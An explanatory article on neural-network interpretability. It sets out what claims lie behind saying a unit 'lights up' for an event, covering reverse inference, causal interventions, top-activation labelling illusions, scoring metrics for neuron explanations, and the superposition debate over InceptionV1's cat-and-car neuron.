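# What it means to say a neural network unit "lights up" for an event: saliency, training-data attribution and causal evidence

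## What is claimed when a unit "lights up" for an event

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it consists of identifying things such as a neuron that becomes active whenever a picture contains a dog, the pixels that mattered most to a classifier, or the training documents behind a chatbot's answer. People commonly say that such a neuron "lights up" for dogs. The phrase can mean anything from a correlation between the neuron's activity and the presence of dogs to an explanation of how the network recognises dogs, and evidence for the correlation is rarely evidence for the explanation.

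### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that encode the input (the brightness of pixels, or codes for pieces of words). Each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label or next word. A neuron is one position in a layer, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input.

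*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. The previous layer holds the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products to get 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets about −3.02. The network then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the first neuron outputs 0.666 and the second outputs 0.

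"Unit" is a wider term than "neuron" and covers any part of a network that yields one number per input. In image networks, a channel applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture and produces a map of numbers, which a researcher reduces to one, for example by taking the largest. A unit can also be a direction in a space with one axis for each neuron in a layer. The layer's activations are a point in that space, and the unit's value is how far along the direction the point lies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is such a direction. The SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of only a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns during training. Cammarata points out in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that anyone who works with SAE features is therefore studying a second model's approximation of the network.

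The weights come from training. Engineers run the network on training examples and compute a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The same calculus gives the slope of an output with respect to a pixel or an activation, which saliency maps use.

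Activations usually vary by degree, so a unit "fires" only relative to a threshold that the researcher picks. In one image study that Feucht and Bau describe, only the top 1% of a channel's values counted as firing. The event, called X from here on, may be something in the input, a condition inside the model or a behaviour in its output.

### Six claims in one phrase

"This unit lights up for X" can stand for at least six claims.

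1. The unit is active when X is present. Its selectivity is how much more active it is then than when X is absent.
2. The unit's activity indicates X. Given that the unit fires, X is probably there.
3. An observer can decode X from the unit, meaning that some rule which takes the activation and returns a guess beats chance on new inputs. High activation need not be the sign of X. A unit that falls silent for X would do as well.
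4. Changing the unit changes the output. In one scene classifier, Feucht and Bau report, removing a single unit that fires on snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent.
5. The unit plays a stated part in a mechanism. Whoever makes this claim owes an account of what drives the unit, what it computes, and how the result reaches the output.
6. Certain training data produced the behaviour. This is a historical claim about how the weights came to be what they are.

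Critics have long objected to treating a claim about a unit's activity as a claim about mechanism. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that pictures of the inputs that most activate a neuron encourage readers to assume, without testing it, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the network's behaviour. They argue that readers also assume the picture represents what the neuron does in general.

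What activates a unit can differ considerably from what the unit does. In many language models, a neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that the layers share. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined one such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. It pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how well neurons detect harmful text and, separately, how well they steer a model's behaviour. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples,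 though generally better than keyword search. They steered about as well as trained methods, so the ranking of methods for detection is a poor guide to their ranking for steering.

Showing that a unit affects the output does not establish the mechanism either. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a network that generates pictures of scenes. Activating "door" units at a chosen spot made the network draw an extra door there, but only where a door made sense, so none appeared in the sky. The units clearly affect doors, but an account of how the network draws doors would also have to explain what prevents it from drawing one in the sky.

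### Brain scans and reverse inference

Popular writing about brain scans made the phrase "lights up" familiar long before today's language models. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that lag neural activity by about five seconds. The glowing patches are artificial colour, and the image is usually a statistical average over many people, as Scientific American's *Five Ways Brain Scans Mislead Us* explained in 2008. In the same article, the philosopher Patricia Churchland complained that subtracting one condition from another and colouring the remainder red makes tiny differences look huge. Most of these measurement problems don't arise in an artificial network, where a researcher can read every activation exactly, but a problem of inference remains.

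In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed that problem under the name "reverse inference". A researcher knows from earlier studies that brain area Z was active when people engaged in mental process X, finds Z active in a new study, and concludes that the people in it are engaging in X. As deduction, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and it would be valid only if Z were active during X and at no other time. One of Poldrack's examples is a study of rats whose striatum, a region tied to reward, was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine. The experimenters concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

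The practice soon led to a public quarrel, which Scientific American's *The Brain Is Not Modular* recounts. In November 2007 the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni and his colleagues reported in the *New York Times* that swing voters who saw the words "Democrat", "Republican" and "independent" showed high amygdala activity, "indicating anxiety". Three days later, Poldrack and 16 other neuroscientists replied that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states. The amygdala is active during fear, but also during arousal and positive emotions.

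In terms of probability, the mistake is to confuse P(active | X), the chance that the area is active given X, with P(X | active), the chance of X given that it is active. Rain and cloud make a simple illustration. If it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and it never rains without cloud, then the chance of cloud given rain is 100%, while the chance of rain given cloud is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities:

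P(X | active) = P(active | X) · P(X) / [P(active | X) · P(X) + P(active | not X) · P(not X)]

Poldrack applied the formula to Broca's area, the textbook language region, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If someone starts with a 50% probability that a comparison involves language, learning that the area is active should raise it to 69%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, and statisticians conventionally count anything below 3 as weak evidence. If they start instead from the share of language comparisons in the database, about 27%, the probability rises to only 45%, so inferring language from activity in the area would be wrong more often than right.

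Smaller regions did better in the same analysis. A cube 4 mm wide gave a factor of 4.5, against 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. A single neuron or SAE feature is much finer, but it may still face the same difficulty, because even very selective units face it when the event is rare.

Suppose that X occurs once in 1,000 inputs, and that a unit fires on 95% of the inputs with X and on 1% of the rest. A firing then multiplies the odds of X by 95, far more than the factor of 10 that conventionally marks strong evidence. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain X, and the unit fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 999 of the 99,900 inputs without X. Only 95 of its 1,094 firings, or about 8.7%, are therefore on X. The unit is reliably active when X is present, but taking its activity to indicate X would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

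A researcher could easily miss this because test sets often contain equal numbers of inputs with and without X. On such a set, 99% of this unit's firings would fall on X, even though the unit itself is unchanged. For 90% of its firings to fall on X at the natural rate of one in 1,000, the unit could fire on at most about one in 9,500 of the inputs without X.

Selectivity is much easier to measure in an artificial network than in a brain. Poldrack told Scientific American that neuroscientists lacked the data to say how selectively active a brain area is. For a unit in a network, a researcher can run as many inputs as the budget allows and count how often the unit activates with and without X. The count still depends on the labels for X, which may be too broad or too narrow. Feucht and Bau mention the possibility that a small language model has one unit for text in capitals where a larger one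 has separate units for acronyms, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A researcher who used "capitals" as the label would then score each of the finer units as unreliable, because each responds to only some text in capitals.

### Two units and one output

Even a unit whose firing indicates X without a single error may contribute nothing to the output. A network small enough to write out in full makes the point. Its input either contains the event (X = 1) or does not (X = 0). The event switches on two units, u1 and u2, and the output equals u1:

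u1 = X, u2 = X, output = u1

Suppose the network runs on a million inputs, some with X and some without. Both units are on when X is present and off when it is absent, and both correlate perfectly with the output. u1 and u2 therefore score the same on any measure of selectivity, indication or decoding. But the output depends only on u1, and deleting u2 would not change it.

The reason that u2 correlates with an output it does not affect is a common cause: X drives both. Neuroscientists meet the same situation in recordings from living tissue. Biswas and Shlizerman (2021), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, note that when neurons A and B are active together, A may be driving B, B may be driving A, or a further neuron C may be driving both. They also describe a partial remedy, partial correlation, which asks whether two neurons still vary together once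 the variation they share with the others has been taken out. In the two-unit network the remedy has nothing to work on, since fixing u1 also fixes u2 and the output. The recordings fit several rival rules for the output equally well, and only a change made by hand separates the rules:

| Rule for the output | X present, nothing changed | X present, u1 set to 0 | X present, u2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
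| u1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| average of u1 and u2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More data of the same kind would never break the tie in the first column of results, because several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats it as the field's deepest statistical problem. The paper distinguishes it from the simpler error of measuring something other than what the claim is about, as when someone reports that a concept is decodable and concludes that the network computes it.

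Observing a value and setting it answer different questions. An observer who sees that u2 = 1 can be certain that the output is 1, because u2 = 1 reveals that X is present, and X has also switched on u1. Now set u2 to 1 by hand on every input, whatever the input contains. The setting cuts the tie between u2 and X, so the value of u2 no longer carries any information about X, and the output is 1 only as often as X occurs, one time in 1,000 at the rate used above. Writers on causal inference mark the difference in notation:

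P(output = 1 | u2 = 1) = 1, but P(output = 1 | do(u2 = 1)) = P(X = 1) = 0.001

With u1 the two quantities agree. Set it to 1 on every input and the output is always 1.

In a network this small, the experiment is unnecessary because researchers can read the rule directly. They also have every weight of a large model if they built it or its makers published the weights, but a path from one unit to the output may run through dozens of layers and millions of multiplications. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats a network, together with the inputs of interest, as a causal model whose variables are the activations. A typical question is what the network would output if a researcher set a given activation to a given value. One way to test this is ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or some other stand-in.

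Common causes can also lie outside the network, in the data. Ski resorts usually appear with snow, so a unit that fires on snow will tend to look selective for ski resorts, whether or not anything later in the network uses it to recognize them. A researcher can test for this by changing X in the input while keeping the rest of the picture or text as constant as possible.

### The claims in one current study

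Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did both kinds of setting, and their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, makes the claims unusually easy to separate. Their units are directions, one for each of 171 emotion words. To find each direction, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, averaged the activations over the stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The directions were most active on passages that matched the emotion. To check that particular words were not responsible, the researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a sentence about having taken Tylenol, a painkiller. The activations changed with the dose, which is better evidence for the claim of activity than any list of strongly activating passages.

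They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to score each activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the scores at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" at −0.74. Given only these correlations, each direction could be a u2. An appealing activity might activate "blissful" while the model chose it through a separate mechanism. So the researchers added a direction to the model's activations on half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303, on a scale where helping someone defraud the elderly scored 583 and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely tracked the earlier correlations (r = 0.85).

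That is good evidence that changing these units changes the output, but much weaker evidence for the claim of mechanism. The push was half the average size of the model's activations at those layers, so the experiments don't show how much the directions contribute at the strengths they reach without intervention. They also don't trace how the direction leads to the choice. Sofroniew and colleagues call these results "initial evidence" that the directions are functionally relevant.

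They also suggest that the directions came from the first stage of training, when language models learn to predict text that people wrote. Predicting what a frustrated customer will write next is easier with some internal representation of frustration. This is plausible, but it is a claim about training, and none of the experiments just described altered the training text. The same problem arises with the two-unit network. Tying the output to u2 instead of u1 would have produced the same loss on every training example. Recording values in the finished network, or setting them by hand, could not establish which training examples or chance differences in the starting weights tied the output to u1.

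## Recording evidence: naming a unit by the inputs that activate it

Sofroniew and colleagues started with a list of emotions and looked for a direction to match each one. Researchers more often start with a unit and look for the event. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the unit's activation on every input.
2. Sort the inputs by activation.
3. Inspect the inputs at the top of the list, often only ten or fifteen of them.
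4. Propose a concept that they have in common.
5. Score how well the concept matches the unit's activations.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) followed the first four steps with Google's language model BERT. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each position in that list as a neuron. They ran the model on 164,246 questions from Quora. Three of the questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On this evidence, "questions about what a song means" looks like a good label for the neuron.

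### One neuron, several datasets

The label did not fit the neuron's top sentences in other datasets. When the researchers ran the same model on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences for neuron 221 began with dates and reported events unrelated to songs, such as an air battle over London in September 1940 and a football club's talks about a new stadium in June 2006. In a sample of sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had seen only one of the three lists could have named the neuron with some confidence.

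To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences and record any pattern they saw. A set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not which of these three kinds it was. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions and 14% of the 29 random draws. Across the study's four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

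The low figure for random draws shows that the annotators were not just inventing patterns. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. A clear theme in a neuron's top-ten list is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is dedicated to that theme, since the list for an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons will usually have a theme too.

The paper gives three causes. First, the datasets occupy regions of BERT's space distinct enough that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its 768 numbers. The most extreme sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences at the far end of a direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Third, the annotators differed in how many patterns they reported.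 One of the six reported 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

The most unusual 1% of Quora questions, those furthest from the others, also filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed these outliers.

Some of what the neurons track does carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four datasets, but if the datasets were independent, chance would produce fewer than one in ten million. Most of the words were ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and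 "that". Someone reading ten sentences would hardly notice a slight excess of "can", so inspecting top examples could easily miss the patterns that generalise and pick out ones that don't.

### Images made to maximise a unit

A researcher can also do without a dataset and construct the input. Dumitru Erhan proposed this in 2009, as Feucht and Bau recount. If h(x) is the unit's activation on an image x, he looked for

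x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values at ρ, since otherwise scaling them up might raise the activation indefinitely. The search usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels much as training adjusts weights, except that it raises the activation instead of lowering a loss. In a network for handwritten digits, the search produced lines and curves in particular positions for neurons in early layers, and whole digits for neurons in late layers.

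People call the resulting pictures feature visualizations. Their main advantage over photographs is supposed to be that they isolate what activates the unit. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the face. A synthetic image could show an eye alone. However, most methods add constraints to keep the picture legible, and these may shape the picture as much as the unit does.

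In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the supposed causal advantage of feature visualizations on people. Someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the activation. The researchers took units from nine layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a photograph that strongly activated each one. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in both, choosing the position that reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

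Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images. "Blurred" references were photographs with everything out of focus except the most important patch. The two lead authors also did the task, to estimate the best performance one could expect.

| Reference images | Online participants correct | Lead authors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
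| Photographs | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
| Both | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Blurred photographs | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Among the online participants, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images and ordinary photographs both helped a little, and by the same amount. People who saw no references were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object would matter. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, a rule that uses no information about the unit, scored 63%, about four percentage points below people who saw the visualizations.

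The test may miss fine distinctions that the synthetic images convey, because a square of fixed size can't cover only an eye. Results also varied between units. One that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy, while accuracy for most was close to chance or only a little above it. But the photographs all came from among the unit's strongest activators, which should favour the visualizations. This evidence gives little reason to trust a synthetic image more than a page of photographs as a guide to what causes a unit to activate.

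### Matching a unit to labelled pixels

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the concept by eye. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses it by calculation. It uses Broden, a collection of images whose individual pixels people have labelled with concepts. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), the method finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of a channel's values exceed. It then marks the regions above that threshold in every image, compares them with the labelled regions for each concept, and gives the channel the concept that fits best.

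Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely the region where a channel fires matches the region people have labelled with a concept. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose that across the dataset a channel fires on 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 15,000 pixels as snow, and 5,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. The score falls if the channel fires where there is no snow or fails to fire where there is, and it reaches 1 only if the two regions match exactly.

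Feucht and Bau describe a later version in which a second network marks the regions, so nobody has to label pixels by hand. This version found units in the later layers of a scene classifier that fired consistently on planes, heads and fur.

Network Dissection can only propose a concept that is on its list. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared labelling methods on networks trained to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The methods that relied on Broden did relatively poorly, probably because Broden has no labels for particular animal species, which neurons in the late layers of such networks often respond to.

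### What a score rewards

Researchers have used many other scores, often without giving a reason for the choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that nearly all of them are functions of the same two lists. One list, a, holds the unit's activation on each input. The other, c, records whether the concept is present in each input, or how probable it is that it is present. For many scores, both lists first have to become zeros and ones. The function B does this, for example by giving 1 to the highest activations and 0 to the rest. If |B(a)| stands for the number of ones in a list, and B(a)·B(c) for the number of inputs where both lists have a one, then

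P(concept | active) = B(a)·B(c) / |B(a)|

P(active | concept) = B(a)·B(c) / |B(c)|

IoU = B(a)·B(c) / (|B(a)| + |B(c)| − B(a)·B(c))

In the paper, "recall" means P(concept | active) and "precision" means P(active | concept). The label is a prediction of when the unit will be active, so recall is the share of the unit's activations that the label predicts. Readers who think of the unit as a detector for the concept will expect the names to be swapped, so writing out the probabilities avoids confusion.

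A small example in the paper shows how the scores differ. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three only, so the correct label is "pet". The scores for four candidate labels are:

| Label | P(concept given active) | P(active given concept) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
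| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has a perfect P(concept | active), because everything that activates the unit is an animal. "Dog" and "cat" each have a perfect P(active | concept), because every dog and every cat activates it. The first score alone does not separate the correct label, "pet", from one that is too broad, and the second alone does not separate it from one that is too narrow. Of the three scores, only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label.

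Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two mistakes into general tests, both of which start with a unit and its correct label. The missing-labels test removes half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until the number of labels has about doubled, to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted a score as passing if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in simulations and on real image and language networks.

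Rare concepts make the tests demanding. Take a unit that fires on exactly those 100 of 100,000 inputs that contain the concept, with an activation of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. Some common scores come out as follows:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept given active) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P(active given concept) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
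| Selectivity | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. It hardly changes when the label is too broad or too narrow, because the concept is absent and the unit is silent on the vast majority of inputs. Selectivity, measured here as a difference between two averages, falls sharply when the label is too broad but barely falls when it is too narrow, because the 50 firings that the label leaves out barely raise the average over the 99,950 unlabelled inputs. So a unit can have high selectivity for dogs and respond just as strongly to cats.

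Five of the 18 scores passed both tests:

- IoU.
- The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of P(concept | active) and P(active | concept).
- Pearson correlation.
- Cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first.
- The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the same two probabilities across all thresholds.

Selectivity (the paper calls it "mean activation difference") failed the missing-labels test, and accuracy failed both that test and the extra-labels test. Most failures came from rare concepts. When a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except P(concept | active) passed the extra-labels test.

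That exception matters because researchers measure P(concept | active) in perhaps the most common kind of evaluation, where they show people the inputs that most activate a unit and ask whether a proposed label fits. Nobody looks at the inputs that don't activate the unit, so making the label broader can't lower the score, and even "animal" would get a perfect one. In the extra-labels test, P(concept | active) didn't fall for any of the real units.

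Researchers who generate new images of a concept and check whether the unit responds to them have the opposite problem. They know their pictures of dogs contain dogs, but they have no labels for everything else that might activate the unit, so their scores tend to favour names for the unit that are too narrow.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct label they knew, such as the final-layer units that each represent one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while P(concept | active) reached 0.67.

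### Explanations that a language model writes

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure for text, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. As Oikarinen and Weng describe it, GPT-4 saw the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron and wrote an explanation of what they had in common. GPT-4 then received the explanation and between five and ten new excerpts, and predicted how active the neuron would be on them. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

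ρ = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on item i, cᵢ is the predicted one, n is the number of items, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the two lists.

This is stricter than asking whether a label fits, because the explanation has to yield numbers that can turn out wrong. Correlation is also one of the five scores that pass. The weakness was the choice of excerpts, about half of which came from the top of the neuron's activation range and half of which were random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on this kind of sample, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, the score fell for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% when it was calculated on all the inputs.

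In the rare-concept example above, the test adds 100 false labels to 100,000 inputs. A random sample of 25 inputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including one of them, so the score will nearly always stay the same. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues similarly found that explanations from the OpenAI study with very high correlations had relatively low F1 scores. Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders used a related kind of sample to score descriptions of features, so the problem isn't confined to neurons.

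Oikarinen and Weng object to another part of the design, the use of one model both to write the explanations and to make the predictions. If GPT-4 misunderstands a term the same way both times, the explanation can score well but mislead human readers. They recommend using different models for the two jobs.

### Beyond the top activations

A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can miss most of its effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting its channels to zero one at a time and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image of a test set. A channel's 15 most activating images, the number that one popular labelling method uses, made up 0.03% of the set and accounted for 0.26% of the channel's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Each of those 15 images mattered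 about nine times as much as the average image in the set, but they were so few that most of the effect came from images that activated the channel less.

Images that activate a neuron less strongly can also differ in kind from the top images. One neuron in ResNet-50's last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A researcher who inspected only the top images would label it "snow" and miss the animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + ..., with weights that fit the whole range of activations.

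In *Beyond Top Activations*, a large 2026 study of how accurate such descriptions are, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues wanted people to judge labels by correlation across all 50,000 images in a test set. Having people check every image for one concept would cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and label. Checking a small random sample would be cheap but useless for most concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images will contain no example of it 84% of the time.

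Their solution was to sample the images unevenly and correct for it afterwards. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text fits an image, to estimate which images contained the concept. They then drew images with a probability roughly proportional to |a × c|, where a is the activation and c is SigLIP's estimate, each measured as a difference from its average. One draw in five did not use the estimate, so every image could be drawn. In the final calculation, an image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in an even sample counted for a tenth as much. The method needed about 15 times fewer images for the same precision.

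The raters also made mistakes, about 23% of the time in a trial on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When a concept is rare, a single rater would mark it as present wrongly far more often than correctly, just as a selective unit's firings mostly occur without the rare event it responds to. The researchers therefore used Bayes' theorem to combine three ratings for each image. If the concept has a prior probability of 5% and all three raters say it is present, the probability rises to 66%. If only two do, it rises to 15%, whereas a majority vote would have treated the concept as certainly present in both cases.

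With these savings, *Beyond Top Activations* could test 100 neurons in each of two image networks for $2,160. It compared five labelling methods and limited each description to a single concept. Oikarinen and Weng's method, which is fitted to the full range of activations, performed best. Two recent methods that use language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The paper attributes this partly to their focus on the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific.

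SigLIP helped to produce the winning descriptions, choose the images and set the prior probabilities for the labels, so this ranking might favour the winner. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the effect of the prior in the 2025 version of the study. When they left SigLIP out of it, the same method still came first, though by a smaller margin. They also suggest that descriptions by language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, whose top examples may be more representative of the rest.

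Even the best method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Squaring that gives 0.04, so a typical description accounted for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater errors explain some of the low score, but not most of it, since the same method scored only 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP supplied all the labels. Limiting each description to one concept explains more. In the automated scoring, a related version of the method rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on ResNet-50 when its descriptions could combine several concepts, about four on average.

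A low score may mean that the method chose a poor description, or that the unit has no good short description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual way of scoring units, through a written sentence, makes these causes hard to separate. For the neuron that responds to both snow and dogs, even a carefully chosen label that names only one would leave part of its activity unexplained.

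## Whether a unit has one meaning: the cat-and-car neuron

A neuron that responds to both snow and dogs is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55). Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020) as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

"Cat or car" is an accurate label for the pictures that most activate 4e:55, but it doesn't explain why one unit would respond to both. *Zoom In* proposed superposition as the explanation, and much of the field was convinced. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that he and his co-authors had misread the evidence.

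### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrated the idea in 2023 with two neurons that represent five concepts. To put exact numbers on it, place five concepts evenly around a circle and let the activations of neurons A and B be the two coordinates of each:

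| Concept present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| lamp | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adding the products. When only a dog is present, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and "lamp", and −0.81 for the other two. Only "dog" exceeds a threshold of 0.5, and the same threshold works when any one of the other four concepts is present alone.

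The scheme can fail when two concepts occur in the same input. A dog and a heart together give activations of 0.19 and 0.59, the sums of their two rows. The later layer then gets 0.19 for "dog", 0.19 for "heart" and 0.62 for "apple", so it detects an apple and misses both the dog and the heart. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about one input in 1,000. If each occurred in 30% of inputs, two or more would occur together in 47%, too often for the scheme to be useful.

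A researcher who sorted inputs by how strongly they activate neuron B would find apples at the top, followed by hearts, and might look for a connection that doesn't exist. The five concepts would work equally well in any of twelve different orders around the circle. Cammarata says that the things a neuron groups together would then reveal almost nothing, so researchers would have to untangle the network, for example with an SAE, before they could study it. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still took it as given that polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models.

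*Zoom In* also appeared to show superposition directly. A car unit in one layer seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons in the next, and the researchers thought this stored information about cars that later neurons could read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In the example above, the packing is useful because of the reading step. Without that step, cars just slightly activate a set of dog neurons. He adds that, to his knowledge, no one has published a second circuit of the same kind.

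### Cats, cars and pool tables

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes opening the grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spending a few seconds thinking about what single thing they might show. His answer was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and the front of a car seen at an angle has a similar outline.

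The labels "cats and cars" and "V shapes" both fit the original images. More images of the same kind would not have helped to choose between them, because every such cat or car also contains a V shape. The labels imply different responses only for other images. A third possibility is that the neuron responds to V shapes in general, but more strongly to those that belong to cats and cars.

| Image | Prediction of "cat or car" | Prediction of "V shape" | Prediction of "V shape, especially in cats and cars" |
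|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | active | active | strongly active |
| Corner of a pool table | silent | active | weakly active |
| Snail's shell | silent | silent | silent |
| Cat or car with no V in view | active | silent | silent |

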